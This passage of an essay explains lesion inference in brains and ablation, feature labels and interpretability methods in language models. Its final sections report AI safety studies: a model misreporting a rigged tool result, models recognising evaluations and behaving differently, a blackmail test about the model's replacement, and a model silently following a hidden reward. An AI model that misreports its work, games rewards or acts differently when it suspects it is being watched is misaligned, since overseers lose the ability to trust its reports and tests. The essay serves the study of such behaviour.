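Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large this error is in real lesions. They collected scans of 581 strokes and assumed, for one voxel at a time, that a deficit occurred whenever a stroke damaged that voxel. They then ran the standard analysis to see where it placed the function. Across 90,469 voxels, the centre of the area it identified was on average 15.7 mm from the true location, far enough to place a function in the wrong lobe. The errors tended to follow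 the branches of the arteries.

The error was about the same when Mah and colleagues assumed that a function depended on a whole area of cortex. In another test, they assumed that damage to either of two separate areas caused the deficit. They chose two areas that other researchers had connected with neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space. The analysis placed the function mostly outside both, in the superior temporal gyrus, where an earlier study of real patients had located neglect. Damage to the two chosen areas could therefore have produced the earlier result, though this doesn't show that the earlier study was wrong.

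Mah and colleagues argue that errors in real studies must be even larger, because real deficits are less tidy than simulated ones. This doesn't strictly follow, since two errors can cancel out, but nobody could rely on that.

Mah and colleagues recommend multivariate analysis, which considers damage across the whole brain at once. In their test with two areas, a multivariate method correctly identified both. More recent simulations in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (2024) also found smaller errors with multivariate methods. Sperber and Umarova (2024), in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, welcomed that study as a step forward "with stumbling blocks". Mah and colleagues warn that the method needs hundreds or thousands of patients, and that it cannot help when the available lesions don't distinguish the possibilities. In the invented example,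 every patient with damage to A also has damage to B, so no analysis could show which of them matters.

A patient with damage to B alone would help settle the question. Moser, Basilakos and colleagues (2016), in *Brain damage associated with apraxia of speech*, describe a patient close to this, whose lesion was largely confined to the left anterior insula and who did not have apraxia of speech. One such patient is limited evidence, since another area may have compensated. *Speech apraxia and oral apraxia*, a multivariate study of 137 patients, found that the insula was the area most often associated with apraxia of speech when it occurred together with oral apraxia, a difficulty in making other mouth movements on purpose. But the two patients who had apraxia of speech alone had intact insulas.

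The loss of other areas therefore seems to cause the disorder too, and the loss of the insula does not seem to always cause it. Researchers have proposed another candidate, the middle precentral gyrus, which lies behind Broca's area and which scientists had thought might only control the larynx. UCSF (2025) describes a study which found that the sequencing of speech movements depends on a network centred on this gyrus.

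### Double dissociations

Damage that impairs one ability and spares another may only show that the first is harder. Someone with a fever may fail at algebra and still be able to add. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability X and kept Y while another has lost Y and kept X. Difficulty alone can't explain both patterns. The study of 137 patients includes a small example. Three patients had oral apraxia without apraxia of speech, the reverse of the pattern in the two patients just described.

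The traditional conclusion is that the two abilities depend on separate modules and that each patient has lost a different one. David Plaut showed in 1995 that this conclusion can be false, using a neural network that he and Tim Shallice had trained to pronounce words by way of their meanings. In this network, the meanings of concrete words such as "chair" included more properties, each represented by a unit, than the meanings of abstract words.

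When Plaut damaged the connections that lead from a word's spelling to its meaning, the network made more errors on abstract words than on concrete ones. When he severely damaged a group of units that correct a roughly right meaning to the exact one, it made more errors on concrete words. Concrete words gain more from this correction because their many properties support each other, so the network reads them better than abstract words when the damage is elsewhere, and worse when the correction fails.

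The network has no separate modules for concrete and abstract words, though a neuropsychologist who saw these two patterns in patients might have inferred them. The dissociation revealed a real difference between two parts of the network, but it would have been a mistake to name that difference after the kinds of word in the test. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size and in the same place had different effects depending on which connections they happened to remove. Two patients selected for their striking contrast may therefore differ partly by chance.

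Malcolm Young, Claus Hilgetag and Jack Scannell argued in 2000 that because brain areas are densely connected, the loss of one changes the activity of many others, and the patient's behaviour reflects all of these changes. They simulated damage to a network based on the known connections between the cortex and the thalamus, then applied the usual methods of inferring function from lesions to the results. Every method they tried, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

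Because brain regions are connected, a second lesion can even undo the effects of the first. *Seeing without a Scene* describes James Sprague's experiments on cats, in which removing the visual cortex of one hemisphere made the animals ignore the opposite side of space. When Sprague also removed the superior colliculus of the other hemisphere, the cats began to respond to that side again. The usual explanation is that each hemisphere inhibits the other, so the first lesion had left the intact side too dominant. Someone who considered only the second lesion might have concluded that the colliculus's function was to make cats ignore things, the same mistake as in Gregory's example of the howling radio.

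Young and colleagues also modelled a simple network that reproduced Sprague's results. They showed that the effects of lesions could reveal which structure contributed to which function, provided that researchers knew how the structures were connected and had defined the functions precisely.

### What lesion evidence can settle

Lesions provide the strongest evidence when they contradict a claim that a part is necessary. If a person has completely lost a region and still performs normally on a sensitive test, the region isn't necessary for that performance, whatever it does in other people. That is why the patients who could barely speak but understood words normally were strong evidence against the motor theory of speech perception. However, *What can we learn from inactivation studies* warns that a remnant of an area can be enough for some tasks, so an incomplete lesion may make the area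 seem less important than it is.

To show that a part does contribute, researchers need control lesions. Quintana and colleagues removed the touch cortex from another group of mice and found a much smaller effect on vision than after removing the visual cortex, so the surgery alone did not explain the loss of sight. Early experimenters cut or burned tissue away, which also destroyed fibres passing through the area, and the loss of those fibres could have caused the deficits they saw. According to *A robust role for motor cortex*, researchers later developed toxins that kill the cells in an area but leave these fibres intact. *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning* (2024) describes a way to make a small lesion and record from nearby neurons before and after it. This lets researchers see how the surrounding circuit changes, whereas earlier studies often had only behavioural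 data.

None of these improvements identifies the operation a part performs, so researchers still need the kind of precise hypothesis Hu and colleagues ask for.

### Ablation in language models

Ablation in a language model avoids some of these problems. A researcher can remove exactly one part and then restore it, and the layout of blood vessels doesn't determine which parts fail together. The model also doesn't heal, because its weights stay the same throughout. Even so, later parts of the network can make up for a missing one.

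Kevin Wang and colleagues asked GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another, normally supply the name "Mary". When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads supplied it instead.

In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied this self-repair across several families of models and on ordinary text. They found that it was common but incomplete, and that its extent varied greatly from one text to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost contribution. They identified two of its causes. The model rescales its activity before choosing a word, so removing one contribution enlarges the others. Some neurons also normally cancel part of what an attention head adds, and they cancel less when the head is missing.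 In both cases the model does the same calculations on a changed input, rather than responding to damage as such.

Self-repair can make a part look less important than it is. In an invented example, an attention head adds 2 points to the model's score for the right word, and later parts add 1.5 points more than usual when the head is missing. Removing the head then lowers the final score by only 0.5, a quarter of what it normally contributes. The models Rushing and Nanda studied are now old, but the problem remains, and Hu and colleagues treat self-repair as the counterpart of the changes that follow a lesion in a songbird.

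The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing activity. Suppose a unit's activity is 11 when a text is about fraud and 9 when it is not, and averages 10.

| Replacement | What changes |
|---|---|
| Zero | The unit takes a value that the rest of the network has never received, and the output may break down for that reason alone. |
| Its average, 10 | The network no longer receives the distinction between the two kinds of text, but the usual level of activity remains. |
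| Its value on another text, 9 or 11 | The network may receive the wrong information about the text. |

Setting the unit to zero is similar to suddenly silencing Nif in a finch, because both remove background input as well as information. Replacing the unit's value with its average preserves most of what Quintana and colleagues would call the permissive contribution. A researcher who reported only the effect of setting the unit to zero might greatly overestimate how much the model uses it to recognise fraud. Hu and colleagues cite Fred Zhang and Nanda, who found that the results of activation patching can also vary with the replacement and with how researchers measure the effect.

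In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (August 2026), Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues examined the inference from a deficit back to a lesion. They damaged a 13-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, then asked it to name 175 drawings from a test for stroke patients. For each of 4,840 damaged versions, they chose one of the model's 40 layers, selected a percentage of its units, and multiplied those units' weights by random noise of a chosen strength. They then trained a second network to infer the layer, percentage and noise strength from the model's answers, including how often it gave, for example, a related word, an unrelated word or no response.

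The network estimated the severity of the damage moderately well. Its estimates accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in the percentage of damaged units and about 32 per cent of the variation in the strength of the noise. The location was harder to estimate. The network identified the exact layer in only 14.8 per cent of cases, against 2.5 per cent by chance, although its estimate was within five layers in 77.6 per cent of cases.

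Yang and colleagues then damaged a fresh copy of the model according to the estimated settings. This closely reproduced the original pattern of errors in 81.4 per cent of cases. A close match was no more likely when the estimated layer was exactly right. In a repeat of the test, choosing the layer at random reduced the share of close matches from 79.9 to 62.8 per cent, while replacing the estimated severity with an average reduced it to 42.4 per cent. The errors therefore depended more on the severity of the damage than on which layer was damaged.

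Yang and colleagues suggest that this reflects redundancy between layers, though they acknowledge that their measurements may be too crude to tell the layers apart. The second explanation deserves at least as much weight, because they damaged whole layers with strong noise and compared patterns of only seven kinds of answer, so many different failures would look alike. A layer chosen at random matched the pattern in 62.8 per cent of cases, which also suggests that the test is fairly easy to pass. Location made some difference, especially in the first few layers, where the network identified the right layer much more often.

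Activation patching and steering already test whether an inferred internal state is sufficient to produce a behaviour, by changing the state and observing the result, so the paper's claim that its method fills this gap is unfair to them. The paper's own findings also show that reproducing a behaviour is not enough to locate its cause, since damage to a different layer often produced the same errors.

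Finally, they applied the trained network to the naming errors of 278 stroke survivors. Among the 108 patients in the main comparison of diagnoses, the estimated percentage and layer of damage both differed between types of language disorder. They had no brain scans of these patients and do not claim that a layer of the model corresponds to a region of the brain.

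## Labels on features in language models: how they are made and how well they hold

A researcher who wants to ablate a feature usually chooses it by its label from thousands or millions. People also use labels to make claims about a model from its active features, as the observer did on seeing "deception" become active during a question about a company's accounts. How much trust such a claim deserves depends on how researchers made the label and what they tested it against.

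### How a feature gets its label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure.

1. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activity.
2. They run a large sample of text through the model and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.
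3. They show a second language model some passages that activate the feature, and it writes a short description. Here it received 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed.
4. They score the description by asking a language model to predict from it where the feature is active in other passages.

One feature was active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat". Its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing a million labels this way costs about $200. The scoring methods they recommend for checking labels cost about $600 per 100,000, roughly thirty times as much per label.

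Researchers score labels in several ways. In simulation, the oldest method, a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. In detection, the model uses the label to decide which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used on trained and random networks, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. They recommend using more than one method, because a label can identify the right words and still be wrong about the contexts in which those words activate the feature.

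### What the strongest examples leave out

Many labels describe only the passages that activate a feature most. To find out what such labels miss, Paulo and colleagues wrote some labels from the strongest examples and others from examples of all strengths. They tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and on 100 that did not.

Labels made from a feature's strongest activations were concise and rarely fitted passages where the feature was inactive, but they missed many weaker activations. Labels made from the whole range of activations covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Testing only on the strongest activations would not have revealed the missed weaker ones, and Paulo and colleagues criticise current practice for relying on a small part of the range.

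Suppose a feature is active in 10,000 passages. The 100 passages where it is most active are all about lying, and so are 10 per cent of the rest. A label writer who sees only the top 100 might label the feature "lying", but that label fits only 1,090 of the 10,000 passages, or 11 per cent. An observer who sees the feature active at an ordinary strength and concludes that the text is about lying will be wrong about nine times in ten.

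Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive passages creates the same problem as Neurosynth's even prior. If a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and its label fits 80 per cent of those passages and 5 per cent of all others, the label is right 87.5 per cent of the time in a balanced test. In ordinary text, however, the feature is active in fewer than 2 per cent of the passages that fit the label. If the feature is inactive, an observer therefore learns almost nothing about whether the topic the label describes is present.

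A label based on inputs may also miss what a feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that caused a Google model to produce words about reputation, but its input-based label scored 0.6 on detection, only a little better than guessing. So they also steered features and scored each label by how well it described the change in the model's text. These scores clearly separated a trained autoencoder from a randomly initialised one. Features that did well on fuzzing scored slightly lower on this test, so some features that seem uninterpretable may only need to be described by their effects.

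### The test of reasoning features

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. To find the features involved, several research groups have compared activity on worked reasoning with activity on other text and called the features whose activity differed most "reasoning features". But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, since written reasoning often uses phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider".

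In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) require a genuine reasoning feature to be more active on reasoning than on other text, not to respond to other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and to stay active when the reasoning is reworded.

They tested 22 configurations. Fourteen paired a layer from one of three models with one of two collections of reasoning text, six covered three further models, and two repeated one configuration with different ways of ranking features. In each, they compared 1,000 passages of reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text and took the features that differed most, usually 100, as candidates.

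In the first test, they found the tokens that activated each candidate most and inserted a few of them, usually three, into 64-token web passages. They also tried inserting short phrases and tokens with their usual neighbours. They classified each candidate by the largest effect of any of these insertions, measured in standard deviations of its activity. The table shows their combined results for the 14 main configurations.

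| Effect of the inserted tokens | Size | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 364 | 26% |

Across the main configurations, 45 to 90 per cent of candidates showed at least a small effect, which is the range Ma and colleagues emphasise. Large effects appeared in 23 to 66 per cent. In two older Gemma models, tested in addition to the main configurations, only 1 to 8 per cent of candidates showed a large effect. The study also took the best result from several kinds of insertion, which makes an effect easier to find. Inserted words therefore explain many of the candidates, but the share depends a good deal on the model and on what counts as an effect.

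The second test examined, for each configuration, up to 20 candidates that the inserted tokens had not activated. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, the passages and tokens that activated a feature. They prompted it to guess which pattern the feature detected, then to write two kinds of counterexample.

- A false positive was a passage without reasoning that contained the pattern. It counted if the feature reached at least half of its strongest activation on the original reasoning.
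- A false negative was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. It counted if activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three of each. It classified none of the 248 features tested in the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, and it classified 236 of them as false leads with high confidence. It also rejected all 117 features from the three other models. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or on formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

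Which features ranked highest also depended on the reasoning text. When Ma and colleagues ranked features on mathematics problems and then on general questions, the two lists of 100 shared only about 11 to 32 features, depending on the model and layer. If the features tracked reasoning itself, the lists should have overlapped more.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why autoencoders might favour such cues. In their simplified model, activity during reasoning has a fixed part of strength *a* in one direction, which stands for a cue such as "wait". It also has a varying part of strength *b*, spread evenly over *n* other directions, which stands for the many ways to word and order the steps. With a penalty λ on active features, the best sparse description keeps the cue at strength *a* − λ/2. But each of the other directions carries so little that including it is seldom worth the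 penalty. The expected share of the varying part's energy (its squared strength) that survives is at most

√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b).

If λ is half of *b*, this limit is 48 per cent for 16 directions, 5 per cent for 64 and 0.3 per cent for 144. A cue as strong as the varying part keeps three quarters of its strength in all three cases. The calculation leaves out training by assuming that the autoencoder already has the right directions. It shows how researchers could find a feature for "wait" when they hoped to find one for reconsidering an answer.

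Ma and colleagues also steered one model along three of its top candidate reasoning features. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. Their abstract calls these changes minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the first two figures. The features clearly affect the output, but strong steering may disrupt the text, so the result is weak evidence about whether they carry reasoning.

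The finding that none of the 248 features passed is also hard to interpret, because the experiments include no positive control, meaning a feature already known to track its concept. Without one, we can't tell how often the procedure would pass a good feature. Even a feature that does track a simple concept, such as coffee, might fail after ten rounds of deliberate search for counterexamples. Gemini also both wrote the counterexamples and judged whether each feature passed.

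Ma and colleagues conclude that a difference in activity between reasoning and other text does not by itself show that a single feature represents reasoning, and that researchers should treat that interpretation as a hypothesis to test. A feature might respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning, and many features together might carry the information.

### The coffee feature that responded to coffins

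Some features respond to a fragment of a word. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's 2024 results for its model Claude 3 Sonnet. They had no access to that model, so they used Meta's openly available Llama 3.1, with ready-made autoencoders for each of its 32 layers. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, labeled by a language model.

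The basic results replicated. A feature in layer 18 with the label "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to words for coffee in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose at each step across four groups of sentences, from unrelated to coffee to directly about it. When Ronge and colleagues turned the feature up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they turned it down, the model no longer mentioned coffee in a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. More abstract features, for sadness and for hypothetical statements with "would have", also behaved as their labels suggested.

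Other labels were wrong. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned the feature down and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for Morocco responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also responded to exposure in photography.

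The "coff" feature's activation and its effect on the output both fitted those letters, but its label was wrong. The word "coffee" presumably occurs far more often than "coffin" in the text that the label writer saw, so the examples gave little reason to doubt that the feature was about coffee. Only a test on words that share the letters but not the meaning could have revealed the problem.

Labels were also a poor guide to differences between features. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features whose labels mentioned coffee. Three of these, in different layers, shared the label "references to coffee" but responded to different words and had different effects when steered. For five coffee features in layer 18, they wrote ten terms to match each label. Only two of the five sets of terms activated the matching feature more than the other four. One of the five features, labeled "drinks,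 particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to "coffee" alone but did respond to "cup of poison".

A feature in layer 15 with a label about climate change was active on 96.67 per cent of all tokens. Even if it were active on every token about climate change, its Bayes factor for that topic could not be much above 1.03, so its being active is almost no evidence of the topic. How strongly it is active might be better evidence.

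Steering gave uneven results too. Turning up a tennis feature a little changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at double the strength. A feature for coffee and health produced mentions of coffee at a strength of 5 but of tea at 6 and 8.

Ronge and colleagues looked for failures and lacked the resources to test a representative sample, so their examples don't show how many labels are wrong. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who plans to use features for safety. They want developers to focus on predicting and controlling a model's output, much as regulators approve a drug on evidence of its effects without knowing every pathway it acts on.

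### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Two teams studying the same model might find different features to label. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether autoencoders find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

To test whether an autoencoder's features are complete, Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. If the smaller autoencoder then reproduced the model's activity better, the new feature had added missing information, and if it did worse, the feature had duplicated information already there. They found many features of both kinds, and the first kind shows that the smaller autoencoders were incomplete.

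A larger autoencoder may merge existing concepts as well as add missing ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and will activate two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one. Training favours the larger one's solution because it penalises active features. The larger autoencoder then has no feature for blue, and a researcher who searches its labels for one might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the colour.

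Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers doubt that larger autoencoders alone will produce a canonical set of features, and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

Autoencoders of the same size can also differ, because training starts from random numbers. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the random seed that sets those numbers. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some feature there, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

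On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of labels for unstable features and 11.3 per cent of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 per cent of labels for unstable features and 32.0 per cent of labels for stable ones. A language model could identify a feature's group from its label alone with 88 per cent accuracy. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions of the next word much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

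Finding the same feature and label repeatedly is a useful check, but it doesn't show that the label is right. If written reasoning nearly always contains the word "wait", 96 autoencoders trained on the same text may all learn a feature for "wait", and a label writer may call it "reconsideration" every time.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable features lie mostly in a restricted part of the space of possible activity, a subspace, and that different autoencoders find much the same subspace. Unstable features are therefore not pure noise. The features can change while the subspace stays the same. For example, three perpendicular directions in ordinary space can be rotated so that no new direction has a similarity above 0.67 with any old one. By the 0.7 threshold, none of the three features has reappeared, but the new set describes exactly the same points.

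The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data built from known directions in a small subspace. The autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the individual directions. In GPT-2, by one measure, the unstable features spread over about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for stable ones. Autoencoders therefore find the shared subspace more reliably than any single feature, but a subspace that large leaves a lot of room for different interpretations.

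### Whether every concept has a feature

Better training could fix this instability if each concept had one true direction. The strong feature hypothesis assumes something like this, in which a network's computation consists entirely of features, each with its own direction and a meaning that people can understand. The weak version is only that networks represent some concepts as directions, and results such as the multilingual coffee feature support it well.

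One objection to the strong version is that there is no natural list of simple concepts. "Furniture", "chair" and "armchair" are all reasonable candidates for a feature, and no fact about the world determines which of them a network should have. A second objection is that some internal quantities have meaning only within a computation. A program that repeats an operation ten times keeps a count of the repetitions, and that count corresponds to nothing in the text it processes. A label writer who sees only texts could not describe such a quantity.

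The most serious objection comes from Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't store explicitly. A chess program may choose a move because it searched thousands of continuations and the average outcome was good, yet store only the choice and not the reason for it. A language model's tendency to mislead people could also arise from many small habits, in which case there would be no single feature to label.

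Researchers who work with autoencoders can accept all of this and still find labels useful. Leask and colleagues say so explicitly, and Ma and colleagues think features remain valuable for analysing and steering models. A researcher can use labels to decide where to look, which is the weak use of reverse inference that Calzavarini and Cevolani defend. A bad label then wastes the few minutes it takes to read the examples. A developer who uses a feature to flag text about fraud can measure how often the feature is wrong, and may accept some errors regardless of its label.

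Declaring a model safe because none of its labels looks dangerous is much harder to justify, since it requires accurate labels, a complete set of features, and a feature for every dangerous tendency. Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, and that Anthropic believed even this was orders of magnitude short of a complete set.

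## Features labelled with deception, evaluation and goals

Mislabeling a feature for "coff" as "coffee" does little harm, but a label such as "deception" or "power-seeking" has more serious consequences because people may conclude from it that a model is dangerous.

Anthropic published labels of this kind in May 2024, in the study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Ronge and colleagues later tried to reproduce. The researchers reported features connected with deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons, alongside features for landmarks and programming errors. They asked readers not to make too much of the existence of such features, since a model can represent the concept of lying, and be able to lie, without doing so.

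The best-known feature in that study was for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned it up, Claude kept mentioning the bridge in conversations about unrelated topics such as pizza. This is a convincing test of the label because anyone can recognise when the model is talking more about the bridge. It is less clear what more "deception" would look like. The model might tell more lies, which would be a reason for alarm, or it might just write more about liars.

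### Reading about an act and performing it

The observer in the accounts example could not tell whether the model was deceiving someone or only reading or writing about deception. Experimenters studying mirror neurons could record the same cell while an animal acted and while it watched another act. Someone labelling a feature, however, normally sees only passages from a large collection of text, where any deception is by someone other than the model.

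During its main training, a language model learns to predict text by other people, including letters from swindlers and dialogue between liars. A feature that helps it predict a liar's next sentence might also help it lie in its own role. But a feature labelled "deception" might equally well track only the topic.

| What happens | Is the text about deception? | Does the model mislead anyone? |
|---|---|---|
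| The model summarises a fraud trial | Yes | No |
| The model plays a swindler at the user's request | Yes | No |
| The model warns a user about a scam | Yes | No |
| The model gives a customer a false account balance | No | Yes |

A feature that tracks the topic would be active in the first three cases and inactive in the last, because a successful lie usually reads like an ordinary statement of fact.

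Even a feature that does respond to the model's own lies could produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose it is active in 90 per cent of exchanges in which the model deceives someone and in 1 per cent of all others. If the model deceives someone in one exchange out of 10,000, fewer than 1 per cent of the exchanges in which the feature is active involve deception.

The timing of the feature's activity also matters. Activity while the model reads the user's message probably reflects the message. Activity just before a false statement could be part of a plan, but activity that begins only after the statement cannot have caused it.

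### Translating activity into paragraphs

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method from Anthropic that replaces short labels with paragraphs. It uses two further copies of the language model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives the model's activity at one token and one layer, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
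2. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the original activity.

Training rewards a close match between the original and the reproduction, so the explanation has to contain information about the activity. After training, the reproduction accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activity.

The reward does not require the explanations to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the match improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking" about as it reads a given text. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post, objects that the explanations take some of their style from these summaries. The wording of a phrase such as "the model suspects" may therefore come from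 the way Opus 4.5 describes a model's thoughts.

The explanations also contain many false claims, and further training did not reduce them. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, because nobody knows the correct answers for claims about the model's thinking.

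Paragraphs have one clear advantage over labels because they can distinguish an instruction to deceive from a warning against it. As Chalmers pointed out, a list of active concepts cannot make this distinction.

### A misreported tool result

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

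The verbaliser's explanations mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model misreported the result, not at the tokens before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. An observer who didn't know where the mentions appeared might conclude that the model had set out to mislead the user.

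The order in which a language model computes supports this interpretation. The model computes its activity at a token only after that token is in the text, then uses that activity to choose the next token. If the answer, 491, was a single token, the activity there came too late to influence the choice of that token, so the activity resembles a reaction to the answer more than a decision to give it.

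According to other explanations, the model had worked out 491 on its own before it called the tool, and later relied on that figure. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active while the model read the problem, contributed more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's result. This is independent evidence of where the answer came from, but it does not directly rule out a plan to deceive.

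The absence of earlier mentions is evidence against a plan only to the extent that the method would have detected one. It did detect one when the researchers asked the same model to complete a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of that first line, the explanation already mentioned "rabbit", the word the model would use to end the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

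But in another test, described below, the method often failed to detect a suspicion that the model had openly written down. The absence of earlier mentions is therefore moderate evidence at best, and it comes from one transcript and one layer. Whatever the reason for it, the model's answer was somewhat misleading, because the user would naturally assume that 491 was the tool's result.

### Whether a model suspects a test

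Developers test a model's behaviour before releasing it, but the results mean less if the model recognises the tests and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model sometimes writes that it might be in a test, but it may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

To measure this in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser on 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations. They could not check the measure directly, because nobody can observe what the model believes. So they varied conditions that should make a model more or less suspicious and looked at whether the measure changed too.

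*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* first compared 16 standard evaluations with ordinary use. In ten evaluations, the model counted as aware of being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten it never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in real conversations with users.

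A rate of 26 per cent is less striking than it sounds, because one explanation out of 50 is enough for a transcript to count as aware. If the tokens were independent, mentions at about six in every thousand tokens would produce that rate. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding assistant also counted as aware, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure had responded to the topic.

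The researchers then steered the model using the difference in activity between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. Adding this direction increased the measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it decreased it. This shows that the verbaliser can report a representation of testing that the experimenters have added. It is weaker evidence that the model suspected a test when it was not steered.

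Finally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude to rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations as more realistic requests. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several differences were within the noise. The measure therefore seems to track how much a prompt resembles a test. This could be because it detects the model's suspicion that it is being tested, or because it only detects exam formats. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

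None of these experiments shows that evaluation awareness affected how well the model behaved. Anthropic had investigated this in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported the results in its 2025 system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. The researchers suppressed internal representations of evaluation awareness while testing the model's conduct. If the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, suppressing these representations should have made it behave worse, and in some tests it did.

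They also steered with control directions, because a strong push in almost any direction can disrupt a model. Only an effect larger than that of the controls is evidence for the label. Even then, the direction may represent more than its label suggests. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that the engineer about to replace it is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined, and an explanation included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Being wary of manipulation is useful outside tests too, so a model that loses this wariness might behave worse for reasons unrelated to recognising a test.

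The blackmail test was also the one in which the verbaliser detected suspicion of a test less often than the model wrote it down. This was partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even the explanations at tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a random control direction in an experiment on rewards. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) defined a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number.

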